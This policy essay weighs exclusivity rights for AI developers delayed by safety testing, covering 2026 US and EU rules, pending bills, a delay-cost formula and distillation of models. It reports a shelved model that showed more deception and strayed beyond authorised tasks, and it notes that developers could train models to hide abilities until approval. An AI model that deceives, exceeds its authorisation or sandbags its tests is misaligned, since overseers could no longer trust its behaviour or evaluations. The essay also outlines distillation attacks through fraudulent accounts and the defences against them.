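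Their safeguards are meant to make staying with patents unattractive. A drug outside the new system would lose the existing five-year, orphan and paediatric exclusivities, and its maker might lose tax breaks for research. Patent examiners and courts would judge drug patents more strictly. The most powerful safeguard would be public purchasing, since federal health programmes account for more than 40 percent of American spending on prescription drugs. Medicare could favour drugs in the new system, negotiate the prices of other drugs much earlier, or refuse to pay for them.

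Durvasula and Ouellette would keep drug patents as a fallback. If a later government cut the new period sharply, firms could return to patents, which would give the government a reason to keep its promise. Inventors who contributed early to a drug could also use their patents to claim a share of the reward from the company that sells it.

Durvasula and Ouellette expect nearly every firm to join if joining were required to sell to Medicare and other federal programmes. If Congress imposed weaker conditions, firms with strong patents would probably keep them, while firms that expected only a few years of protection would take the 12 years. Average protection would then rise, and the lawsuits over the most valuable drugs would continue.

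## AI testing rules and what a delay costs a developer

AI developers face no wait comparable to the years of trials that drug law requires. As of December 2026, neither American nor European law requires them to get approval before releasing a frontier model, though European law does require tests. Developers still withdrew, postponed or abandoned several models in 2026, sometimes under government pressure. Models lose value so quickly that even a few weeks' delay can be expensive, but a delay costs much less if competitors must wait too.

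### What is compulsory

Federal review in the United States is voluntary. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who get it ahead of the public. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

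An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

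California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is binding but works mainly through disclosure. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that developers design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The state can fine a developer that breaks the commitments in its published safety framework, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. A developer must therefore run any test it has promised, but it chooses what to promise and needs no permission to release the model. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

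The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it starts selling a model.

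### Bills that would let the government stop a release

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the federal government such a power. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That first version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would have required their developers to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks by the day of its release, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have had to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government.

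Under that version, a developer could have released an ordinary model without waiting for anyone's approval. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

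Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug law because it would require approval before release.

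In September, Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They were also considering whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions, as Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. In October, Anthropic offered lawmakers its own draft, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes.

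| Proposal | Stage | Who would assess the model | When the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | Independent organisations | If the model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent organisations | By withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
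| Senate negotiators' draft | No published text; talks stalled in September | In dispute | If the government judges the model unsafe, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Presented to lawmakers | Developers and independent evaluators | If it imminently risks more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |

Only the MONITOR Act would clearly make every covered model wait, as every new drug must. The SAFE AI Act could have a similar effect in practice, because government evaluators would test each model before its developer used it, even internally. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply until 18 months after it became law.

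### The argument over a release gate

Anthropic (2026) argues in its policy framework that transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI. A published warning does not keep a dangerous model off the market. The company wants developers to test their models against four categories of severe risk and publish a summary of the results, with government authority to block dangerous deployments as a further safeguard. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that policymaking was built for a slower world, which is an argument for creating that authority before it is needed.

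Recent events support this to some extent. Ziosi reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Anthropic is also large enough to bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small company, so its support doesn't show that the rules would be cheap.

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, Castro rejects the comparison with drugs. Castro argues that a drug acts physically on the body, while a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing, and that the United States has long refused to make publishers seek permission. Developers often build models in months, Castro adds, so even modest delays matter, and officials would use approvals to favour or punish particular companies. Meanwhile, foreign firms would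 keep releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Castro would instead give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with developers.

Castro cites the Federal Aviation Administration as a slow regulator because it takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. That timescale is a poor guide to AI, where the dispute over the executive order was about 14, 30 or 90 days. The objection about foreign models is harder to answer, and it affects both the cost of a delay and its safety benefit.

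The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes an FDA for AI, but *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the present informal system is worse in some respects. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a company knows the procedure in advance. The White House has pressured developers without a public standard, published reasons or a means of appeal. Some Democrats share the complaint. In August, five senators demanded answers about the administration's unpredictable oversight (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

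This criticism is an argument for a law with limits. Londoño asks Congress for clear rules that cover only significant risks. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had several of the safeguards Londoño wants, including time limits, written reasons and court review.

Any pre-deployment testing rule also needs a test that can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. In a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the proposal's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A drug regulator can check whether patients on the drug did better than patients on a placebo. Without a comparable measure, an AI regulator may let dangerous models through or hold back safe ones, and developers can't predict how long they will wait.

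### Delays in 2026

The government interrupted sales of Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic had released it. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the White House used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend access for foreign users, amid concern about the cyber abilities of its models. Anthropic found it too complicated to shut out only those users, so it withdrew the model from everyone. The model returned some weeks later with new safeguards that limited its abilities and passed more requests to weaker models. Londoño reports that Anthropic had tested the model with government officials beforehand and says it received assurances that the model was safe. The testing did not prevent the interruption, and because it came first, it did not cause the lost weeks either.

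OpenAI also delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Londoño does not say how long the delay lasted. Since the review was officially voluntary, a law that compensated developers only for compulsory delays might give OpenAI nothing, even if the company felt it had no real choice.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers probably waited only weeks for a new top model, but GPT-6.1 Astra never earned the income OpenAI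 had expected from it.

Anthropic's pauses were precautions. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it has set no end date. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Only the halt on releases keeps finished models from customers. The training delay postpones a model that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic can use the time to improve it.

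These cases provide little evidence of how long a compulsory test would take. Only OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed directly from test results, and no rule had required it. Routine testing may also cause little or no delay if a developer runs the tests while preparing the launch. If the launch would have taken another month anyway, a 30-day review during that month would not reduce sales.

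Whether a developer should be compensated also depends on what caused the delay. A developer can fairly claim compensation when a rule holds back a finished, safe model, but the claim is much weaker when the model fails a test and the developer needs time to repair it. Compensating for that repair time would reward the company for building a faulty model.

### What six weeks cost

A drug firm's patent runs during the trials, but a developer that keeps a model secret can hold it back for a year without losing any legal right. By then, though, competitors may have released something better or cheaper.

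AI developers release new versions quickly. Anthropic had Fable 5 back on sale by mid-July 2026 and released Fable 5.2 less than four months later, on 9 November. Developers may keep selling an old model for a while, but customers who want the best model have a reason to switch.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. His estimate uses general benchmark scores, and the gap can be wider in a particular field. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cyber abilities.

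These figures don't directly measure how fast a model's income declines, but a simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model could earn the most on the day its developer finishes it, and that a fixed share of its earning power, s, survives each year whether or not it is on sale. If the release comes d years late, then

share of lifetime income lost = 1 − s^d

The developer loses everything the model would have earned during the wait. Income after release falls at the same rate but starts lower, so the total shrinks to s^d of what it would have been, where s is the share of earning power that survives each year and d is the delay in years. If s is 30 percent, a six-week delay leaves 0.3^(6/52), or about 87 percent, of the total, a loss of about 13 percent.

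The table applies the formula to the three review periods in the dispute over the executive order, as well as to six weeks.

| Delay | Lost if 50% survives each year | Lost if 30% survives | Lost if 10% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 30 days | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 6 weeks | 8% | 13% | 23% |
| 90 days | 16% | 26% | 43% |

At 30 percent survival, a six-week delay costs the developer the same share of its income as an extra year of trials costs the maker of the slow drug described earlier. The developer loses a twentieth of the model's income if the delay is 14 days and a quarter if it is 90 days, a difference in time that might seem trivial to a drug regulator.

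The 30 percent is an assumption and could be too high or too low. If a developer had to match the 13-fold yearly fall in prices and sold no more than before, its revenue would fall to about 8 percent of its starting level after a year, and a six-week delay would cost about 26 percent. But lower prices attract more use, the developer's own costs also fall, and some customers stay with a model they know. The loss also depends on how revenue declines over time. If a model earned a steady income for six months and its developer then replaced it on a fixed date, a six-week delay would cost 23 percent.

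Even with the right survival rate, the formula can overstate the loss because the developer keeps selling its previous model during the delay. Subscribers who would have paid the same price for the new model bring in just as much money. The loss comes from customers who leave, never sign up, or would have paid more. The formula can also understate the loss if customers switch to a competitor during the delay and do not come back.

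A gate may work less well if a delay costs the developer more than the fine for defying it. Suppose a model would bring in $10 billion over its lifetime, so that a six-week delay costs $1.3 billion. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, or up to $420 million for a single violation lasting six weeks. A company that considered only money could find it cheaper to pay the fine. The bill also made wilful violations a crime, which would probably be the stronger deterrent.

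### If every developer has to wait

The 13 percent loss assumes that one developer waits while its competitors carry on. If all developers have to hold back each new model for six weeks, the models that would overtake it also arrive six weeks late, so it stays ahead for as long as it would have without the delay. The developer receives the same income six weeks later, which at an interest rate of 10 percent a year reduces the value of that income by about 1 percent.

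Testing delays don't accumulate from one model to the next as long as developers can work on the next model during the wait. If every model is released six weeks after it is finished, the interval between releases stays the same. But if developers need income or feedback from customers before they can continue, development slows down.

However, no national rule would bind every competitor. If half of the yearly decline in a model's earning power comes from firms outside the rule, a six-week wait costs about 7 percent before interest. Castro's objection about foreign models is strongest here. By Raschka's estimate, a 90-day wait for closed models would use up their entire lead over the best open-weight model, and a 30-day wait about a third of it. The effect might be smaller, because a follower that trains on the leader's outputs can't begin until the leader releases its model.

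The rule could also affect domestic developers unevenly. Under the executive order, only models above a threshold of cyber ability qualify for review, so a developer whose model falls just below it can sell at once while the leader waits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required an outside assessor only for the very largest developers. There are good safety reasons to focus on the most capable models and the biggest companies, but this puts the delay on the firms that stand to lose the most from it.

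Differences in review speed would matter just as much. If one developer's review takes 90 days and all its competitors' reviews take 30, it loses about as much as if it alone had waited 60 days, or 18 percent at 30 percent survival. A regulator could therefore favour a company by reviewing its competitors' models slowly, without rejecting any of them. A fixed deadline for every review would remove much of that power, though it might also force a decision before the testers had finished.

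In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were concerned about the speed of development rather than the length of a test, but the commercial problem is similar, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

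The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of the harm to a developer. If one developer waited six weeks alone and another waited six weeks along with all its competitors, the first would lose more than ten times as much on these assumptions. A formula that counts only time, like the one in drug law, would give both the same extension of exclusivity.

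## What an exclusive right over an AI model could protect

When generics arrive, a brand-name drug loses most of its sales, so a law that keeps copies out protects most of the company's income from that drug. A developer of a frontier model loses sales mainly because competitors build newer models. A ban on copying would not prevent that loss, and a right to block independently built models would go further than drug law normally does. Lawmakers could grant a developer at least four kinds of exclusive right: over its test evidence, copying of its model, competing models, or particular customers.

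### Rights over test evidence

The closest equivalent of data exclusivity would bar a second developer from relying on the first developer's test results. A generic drug maker needs the original manufacturer's trial results because it sells the same drug, but a competing AI developer sells a different model. A regulator would want to test that model regardless of the first model's results, so the exclusive right would cover evidence that the first developer's main competitors don't need.

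The right would matter more to companies that adapt a tested model. But Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that fine-tuning (further training) can change a model's behaviour and abilities. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, can also alter the risk. A regulator that accepted the original results for every adapted version could therefore miss new dangers.

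Followers may gain more from what the regulator learned than from the test results themselves. Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied high-risk medical devices in the United States and found that the first device of a new type spent about 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review than later ones. Stern estimated that a delay of that length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing such a device to market. The technology's novelty explained little of the difference, but reviews became much shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines on what it expected. Small firms were also less likely to be first with a new type of device, as one would expect if going first costs them relatively more.

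AI developers could face the same problem. If reviews took 30 days for followers and 34 percent longer for the first model with a new ability, the pioneer would wait ten extra days. If a model loses 70 percent of its earning power each year, that delay would cost the pioneer about 3 percent of the model's lifetime income. A right over test results would not shorten the wait, but published guidelines might, and Stern's findings suggest that regulators should write them early.

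American pesticide law offers a milder version of this right. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the maker of a new active ingredient has exclusive use of its test data for ten years after registration. Followers may then rely on data less than 15 years old if they offer to pay for it, and older data is free. If the companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it, and the follower can start selling in the meantime. The statute has no formula for the price, so companies have argued over whether a follower owes a share of the testing cost or a share of what it gains by entering sooner. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that applying these terms to data submitted after Congress set them was not an unconstitutional taking, because companies knew the terms when they applied.

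For AI, a payment rule would suit test methods better than test results. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on a new way to test whether models can help build a biological weapon, and three competitors later use it. If all four split the cost equally, each competitor would pay $15 million and the developer would recover $45 million. The regulator could enforce the rule easily because every applicant has to explain how it tested its model. Competitors could still enter the market, and good methods would spread. But a six-week delay would cost the model described earlier $1.3 billion of its $10 billion in lifetime income, and sharing the cost of tests would restore almost none of that.

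A strict ban on using the pioneer's testing methods would be worse for safety. Followers would have to invent their own tests, and some would be weaker. Independent tests can find problems that the pioneer's tests missed, but a regulator can ask for independent tests without banning the use of the pioneer's.

### How much copying takes place

Protection against distillation, in which a copier trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, would come closer to what a drug company gets. The copier's model learns more if the copier also obtains reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. The copier can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. It does all this without seeing the stronger model's weights, the numbers set by training that make up the model.

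Distillation is widespread. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said AI companies generally do this to one another. Developers also distill their own large models into cheaper ones. American companies object mainly to competitors who get access by deception.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a think tank on technology and national security, puts the total at at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts. One of the accused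 companies, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. SCSP cautions that all these figures are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) similarly accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and report that it made development much faster and cheaper. They also say Moonshot AI took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

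It is much harder to tell how much of a follower's ability comes from copying. Sokhansanj notes that Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to Moonshot or MiniMax, although DeepSeek's models are among China's best. But the comparison leaves out the GPT, Gemini and Grok models that the agencies say DeepSeek also distilled, and any use of Claude that Anthropic didn't detect. SCSP credits Chinese companies with real engineering advances and warns that benchmark scores can't separate those from the effects of distillation.

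*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the bill, believes foreign competitors can stay six to 12 months behind American developers for 5 to 10 percent of the spending. This is a politician's estimate, and it doesn't measure how many customers the distilled copies take from the original developer, which is the number that matters for compensation.

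### What the law already forbids

Existing law gives developers little protection against distillation. Sokhansanj explains that copyright covers a model's software code, which a distiller never copies. The model's answers generally have no human author, so the developer can't claim copyright in them either. Patents don't help much because a distiller can reproduce what a model does without using any patented method.

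Trade secret law protects information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. Developers' best argument is that mass extraction reveals more than any normal customer could learn. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a public website, but that case concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code. Sokhansanj thinks the argument would probably fail against distillation as developers describe it, unless the copier also obtained something hidden, such as complete reasoning traces.

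Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which a company studies how a product behaves without seeing how its maker built it. According to the commentary, the main legal dispute is over contracts, since most frontier developers' terms of service forbid automated extraction. Those terms may be hard to enforce, partly because the developer owns no copyright in the model's answers. They also bind only those who accepted them, so they don't bind a company that merely downloads the distilled model.

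The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may be more useful. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't break this law merely by using information for an improper purpose if they are allowed to access it. But a distiller that returns under false identities after a developer closes its accounts may be evading a real barrier to access. Sokhansanj therefore recommends pursuing fraudulent access rather than giving developers property rights in their models' answers.

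Developers have tried combining several of these claims in one lawsuit. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used deceptive prompts to extract trade secrets, breached a contract and accessed a computer without authorisation (Patently-O, *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, 2025).

A new right could go further by letting a developer sue anyone who trained a model on its outputs without permission during a protected period, even if they had obtained access honestly. It would also need to cover companies that sell or host the copy, because the copier may be abroad. Proving a case would be difficult because Chinese companies often send requests through "transfer stations", resellers that hide who sent them. SCSP notes that using one doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

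Congress has not yet decided what counts as an offence. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan sponsors with George Whitesides, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards against distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reports that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open-weight developers.

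### What protection from copying is worth

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much income copying takes from a developer. Count a model's income in its first year on sale, if its developer releases it on time, as 1. Each year, 30 percent of its earning power survives ageing, meaning the arrival of better and cheaper models that competitors built independently. Copying then takes a third of what remains, so 20 percent survives. Lifetime income without protection is

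1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

If the law stopped all copying, each year's income would be 30 percent of the previous year's, and lifetime income would rise to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 1.43 times the first year's income. A six-week delay would leave 87 percent of that, or 1.24. The developer would have earned 1.25 with neither the delay nor the protection, so complete protection from copying would roughly offset a six-week delay.

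The table gives lifetime income for other delays and for a right that prevents only half the loss from copying. A figure above 1.25 means the developer gains more from the right than it loses from the delay.

| Delay | No protection | Half the copying loss prevented | All of it prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 30 days | 1.13 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| 6 weeks | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.24 |
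| 90 days | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

The close match at six weeks depends on the assumptions. If copying took only a tenth of the remaining income each year, complete protection would leave the developer about 9 percent worse off than with neither the delay nor the right. The calculation also assumes that copies take no sales in the first year. If they took sales from the day of release, the developer would end up about 16 percent better off. If a testing rule made every competitor wait too, the delay would cost only about 1 percent, so protection would raise the developer's income by about 13 percent, nearly all of it rent.

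Developers can also stop much of the copying without a new right. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes layered defences, including training, filters and the detection of coordinated accounts. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in one of OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

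The companies reported these results themselves, and copiers may find ways around the new defences. Less data also doesn't necessarily reduce lost sales by the same proportion. But if technical measures already prevented nine-tenths of the loss, a perfect legal right would add only slightly more than 1 percent to the developer's income in this example, too little to make up for a 13 percent loss from delay.

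The defences can reduce safety. O'Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for customers to notice when an automated process is going wrong and to stop it in time. The security agencies also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, which could mislead a customer who was wrongly suspected. If a legal right deterred copying well enough, developers might have less reason to take such measures, which is a point in its favour. But they would still need them against foreign copiers who ignored the right.

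### Who would feel a right against copying

Distillation can spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards, so stopping it might protect the public as well as the developer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which Anthropic alleges distilled cyber abilities from leading American models. An American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

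Such cases support action against dangerous copying, but they don't show that a private right is the best way to take it. A developer could use the right against a harmless small model as easily as against a hazardous one. It might also decline to sue a dangerous copier if the lawsuit would cost more than the developer could recover. The government has a stronger interest in stopping such a copier and can bring criminal charges or impose sanctions.

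A court order would also be easiest to enforce against American companies, including small open-weight developers that use honest accounts to distill larger models. Sokhansanj warns that broad rights over outputs would concentrate the industry further, and thinks it would be unfair for developers to learn from everyone else's work while stopping others from learning from theirs. American developers face lawsuits from media companies and artists who say the developers trained on their work without permission or payment.

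The fairness objection is less persuasive when a company opens thousands of false accounts to copy a model. A narrow, temporary right could cover systematic extraction by deception and leave ordinary research alone. It would add little to the hacking law, except to make the claim easier to prove and perhaps allow claims against sellers of the copy.

### A temporary ban on similar models

Only a ban on competitors' models could address the main source of the loss. Once a model had passed its tests, the regulator would bar anyone else from releasing one of similar ability for some time. Even the seven-year exclusivity for rare-disease drugs doesn't go this far, since it lets a different drug compete for the same patients.

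Regulators would first have to decide which models were similar. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulation works partly because it has an identifiable object, the molecule. AI has no equivalent. Developers and their customers can change a model in many ways, and it is unclear when a changed model should count as a new one. A newly trained model might not count as new if its design and data are much the same as an old one's. Any testing rule would face these difficulties, but a mistake would do more harm if it could also shut a competitor out of the market.

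A regulator could use benchmark scores to judge whether two models are similar, but the limit it chose would be arbitrary. SCSP cites an index combining more than 50 benchmarks, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. A limit of five points would make these models similar, but a hospital might care only about medicine, in which the lower-scoring model could be better.

The ban would also give competitors a reason to do badly on the test. To avoid the protected range, a developer could train its model to hide some of its abilities until after approval, which would undermine testing meant to reveal what the model can do. If the ban covered only models at or below the protected level, competitors could still take the protected developer's sales by releasing a better model. If it covered better models too, it would hold back progress for every customer.

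It would have to last a long time to make up for even a short delay. Suppose that the yearly loss of earning power comes entirely from competitors' new models, which the ban keeps off the market. They continue their work, however, and release everything they have finished when the ban ends. The protected model then earns at a steady rate during the ban and afterwards falls to the level it would have reached without it. To restore the lost income, the length of the ban, x, must satisfy

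0.3^d × (1.2x + 0.3^x) = 1

Here d is the delay, and d and x are both in years. The 1.2 is the continuous yearly rate of decline that leaves 30 percent of the starting value after a year. To make up for a six-week delay, x would have to be about half a year, so customers would go 26 weeks without a newer model from any competitor. If half the decline came from foreign models outside the ban, the ban would have to last about 42 weeks.

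The developer that passed testing first, perhaps by only a few days, would gain the most. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, November 2026. Under a ban on rival models, one company would have had the market to itself, and the other could not have sold the model it had paid to develop and test. A developer that wasn't confident of finishing first might not compete. Those that did compete would have a reason to submit their models before they were ready.

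Fewer developers might make a regulator's job easier. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval systems may work better in industries with few firms, because regulators can see what each one is doing and large companies can afford to comply. But the high cost of training frontier models already limits the number of developers, and the public would have to give up competition to reduce it further.

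Foreign and open-weight models would weaken the ban from the start. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier. Its seven-month investigation included briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. A company can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into other products, which makes it very hard to trace. If the ban kept OpenAI's newest model from Anthropic's customers, some of them would switch to a Chinese model that may never have gone through the American tests.

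Congress could try to ban those models as well, but the US government has so far avoided a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had added no company to its trade blacklist over distillation. Even with a ban, everyone who had downloaded the models would still have the files.

### Reserved government contracts and regulated uses

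The government could instead reserve certain customers for the first developer to pass safety testing. For a limited time, federal agencies might buy only its model, or hospitals and banks might use only that model for particular tasks. Competitors could still sell to everyone else, so this would do much less damage than a general ban.

It would also be easier to enforce. The government controls its own purchases, and regulated businesses already answer to inspectors. Foreign models would be less of a problem too, because agencies can refuse to buy them. Zhou describes bans on government purchases as one of Washington's main tools against Chinese models.

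The value would vary greatly between developers. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's income comes from the reserved customers, and that exclusivity triples those sales for a year. The developer gains 10 percent of its first-year income, or about half the loss from a six-week delay if copying has no effect. A company that sells mostly to consumers might gain almost nothing, while one with a large defence business could gain far more than it lost. The reward would come at the expense of taxpayers and patients, through higher prices or a worse choice of models.

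Relying on a single supplier is also risky. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for some weeks in 2026, and agencies allowed to use only that model would have had no approved substitute. A flaw in the protected model would also affect every agency at once. The government could instead require testing for sensitive uses and approve every model that passes. This would give developers a reason to be tested and let the government keep its choice of suppliers.

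### What developers would owe in return

In 1984 drug companies accepted easier generic entry as part of the law that extended their patents. Patients pay high prices for some years and then get cheap copies that work as well as the drug did when it was approved. An AI model, by contrast, is worth much less by the time its protection ends. If 30 percent of its earning power survives each year, a developer earns 70 percent of the model's lifetime income in the first year and 91 percent in the first two. At that rate, customers would have lost most of their interest in the model by the time even a one-year right ended.

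The public might not get a copy of the model even after the exclusive right expired. A patent describes the invention so that others can make it when the patent expires, but developers of closed models keep the weights secret. Congress could require them to publish the weights when protection ended. That would be the closest equivalent of generic entry, but it would be dangerous for a model with serious cyber or biological abilities, since nobody could recall the weights afterwards.

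A safer condition would let other companies distill the model once the protected period ended. The developer would have to sell them access on ordinary terms and could no longer use contracts or technical defences to stop them, except where a particular ability was dangerous. The copies would have to pass the same tests as any other model. Competitors could prepare in advance, as generic drug makers can, so that they could release copies as soon as the period ended. Without such a condition, the developer could keep blocking distillation by technical means and would have given up nothing.

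AI models become outdated quickly, so the public should receive most of what it gets in exchange for exclusivity when a model is released. Developers could publish their test methods and results then, leaving out secret test questions and instructions for causing harm. Gervais would let scientists and even competitors use a protected drug for non-commercial purposes during its exclusivity. A similar condition for AI could give outside researchers enough access to check the developer's results while customers are still using the model.

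## Whether exclusivity would make AI testing more thorough

A law can require developers to run particular evaluations before releasing a model, but it can't easily specify how thorough they should be, such as how many ways testers should try to get past a safeguard or how long they should investigate a strange result. Exclusivity would make testing more thorough only if it led developers to put more effort into this work than the law already requires. Whether it would depends mainly on what developers have to do to earn it. Granting exclusivity for passing the tests can give them a reason not to find problems. Rewarding good evidence could work better, but outsiders often can't tell how good the evidence is.

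### Why a prize for passing can reduce effort

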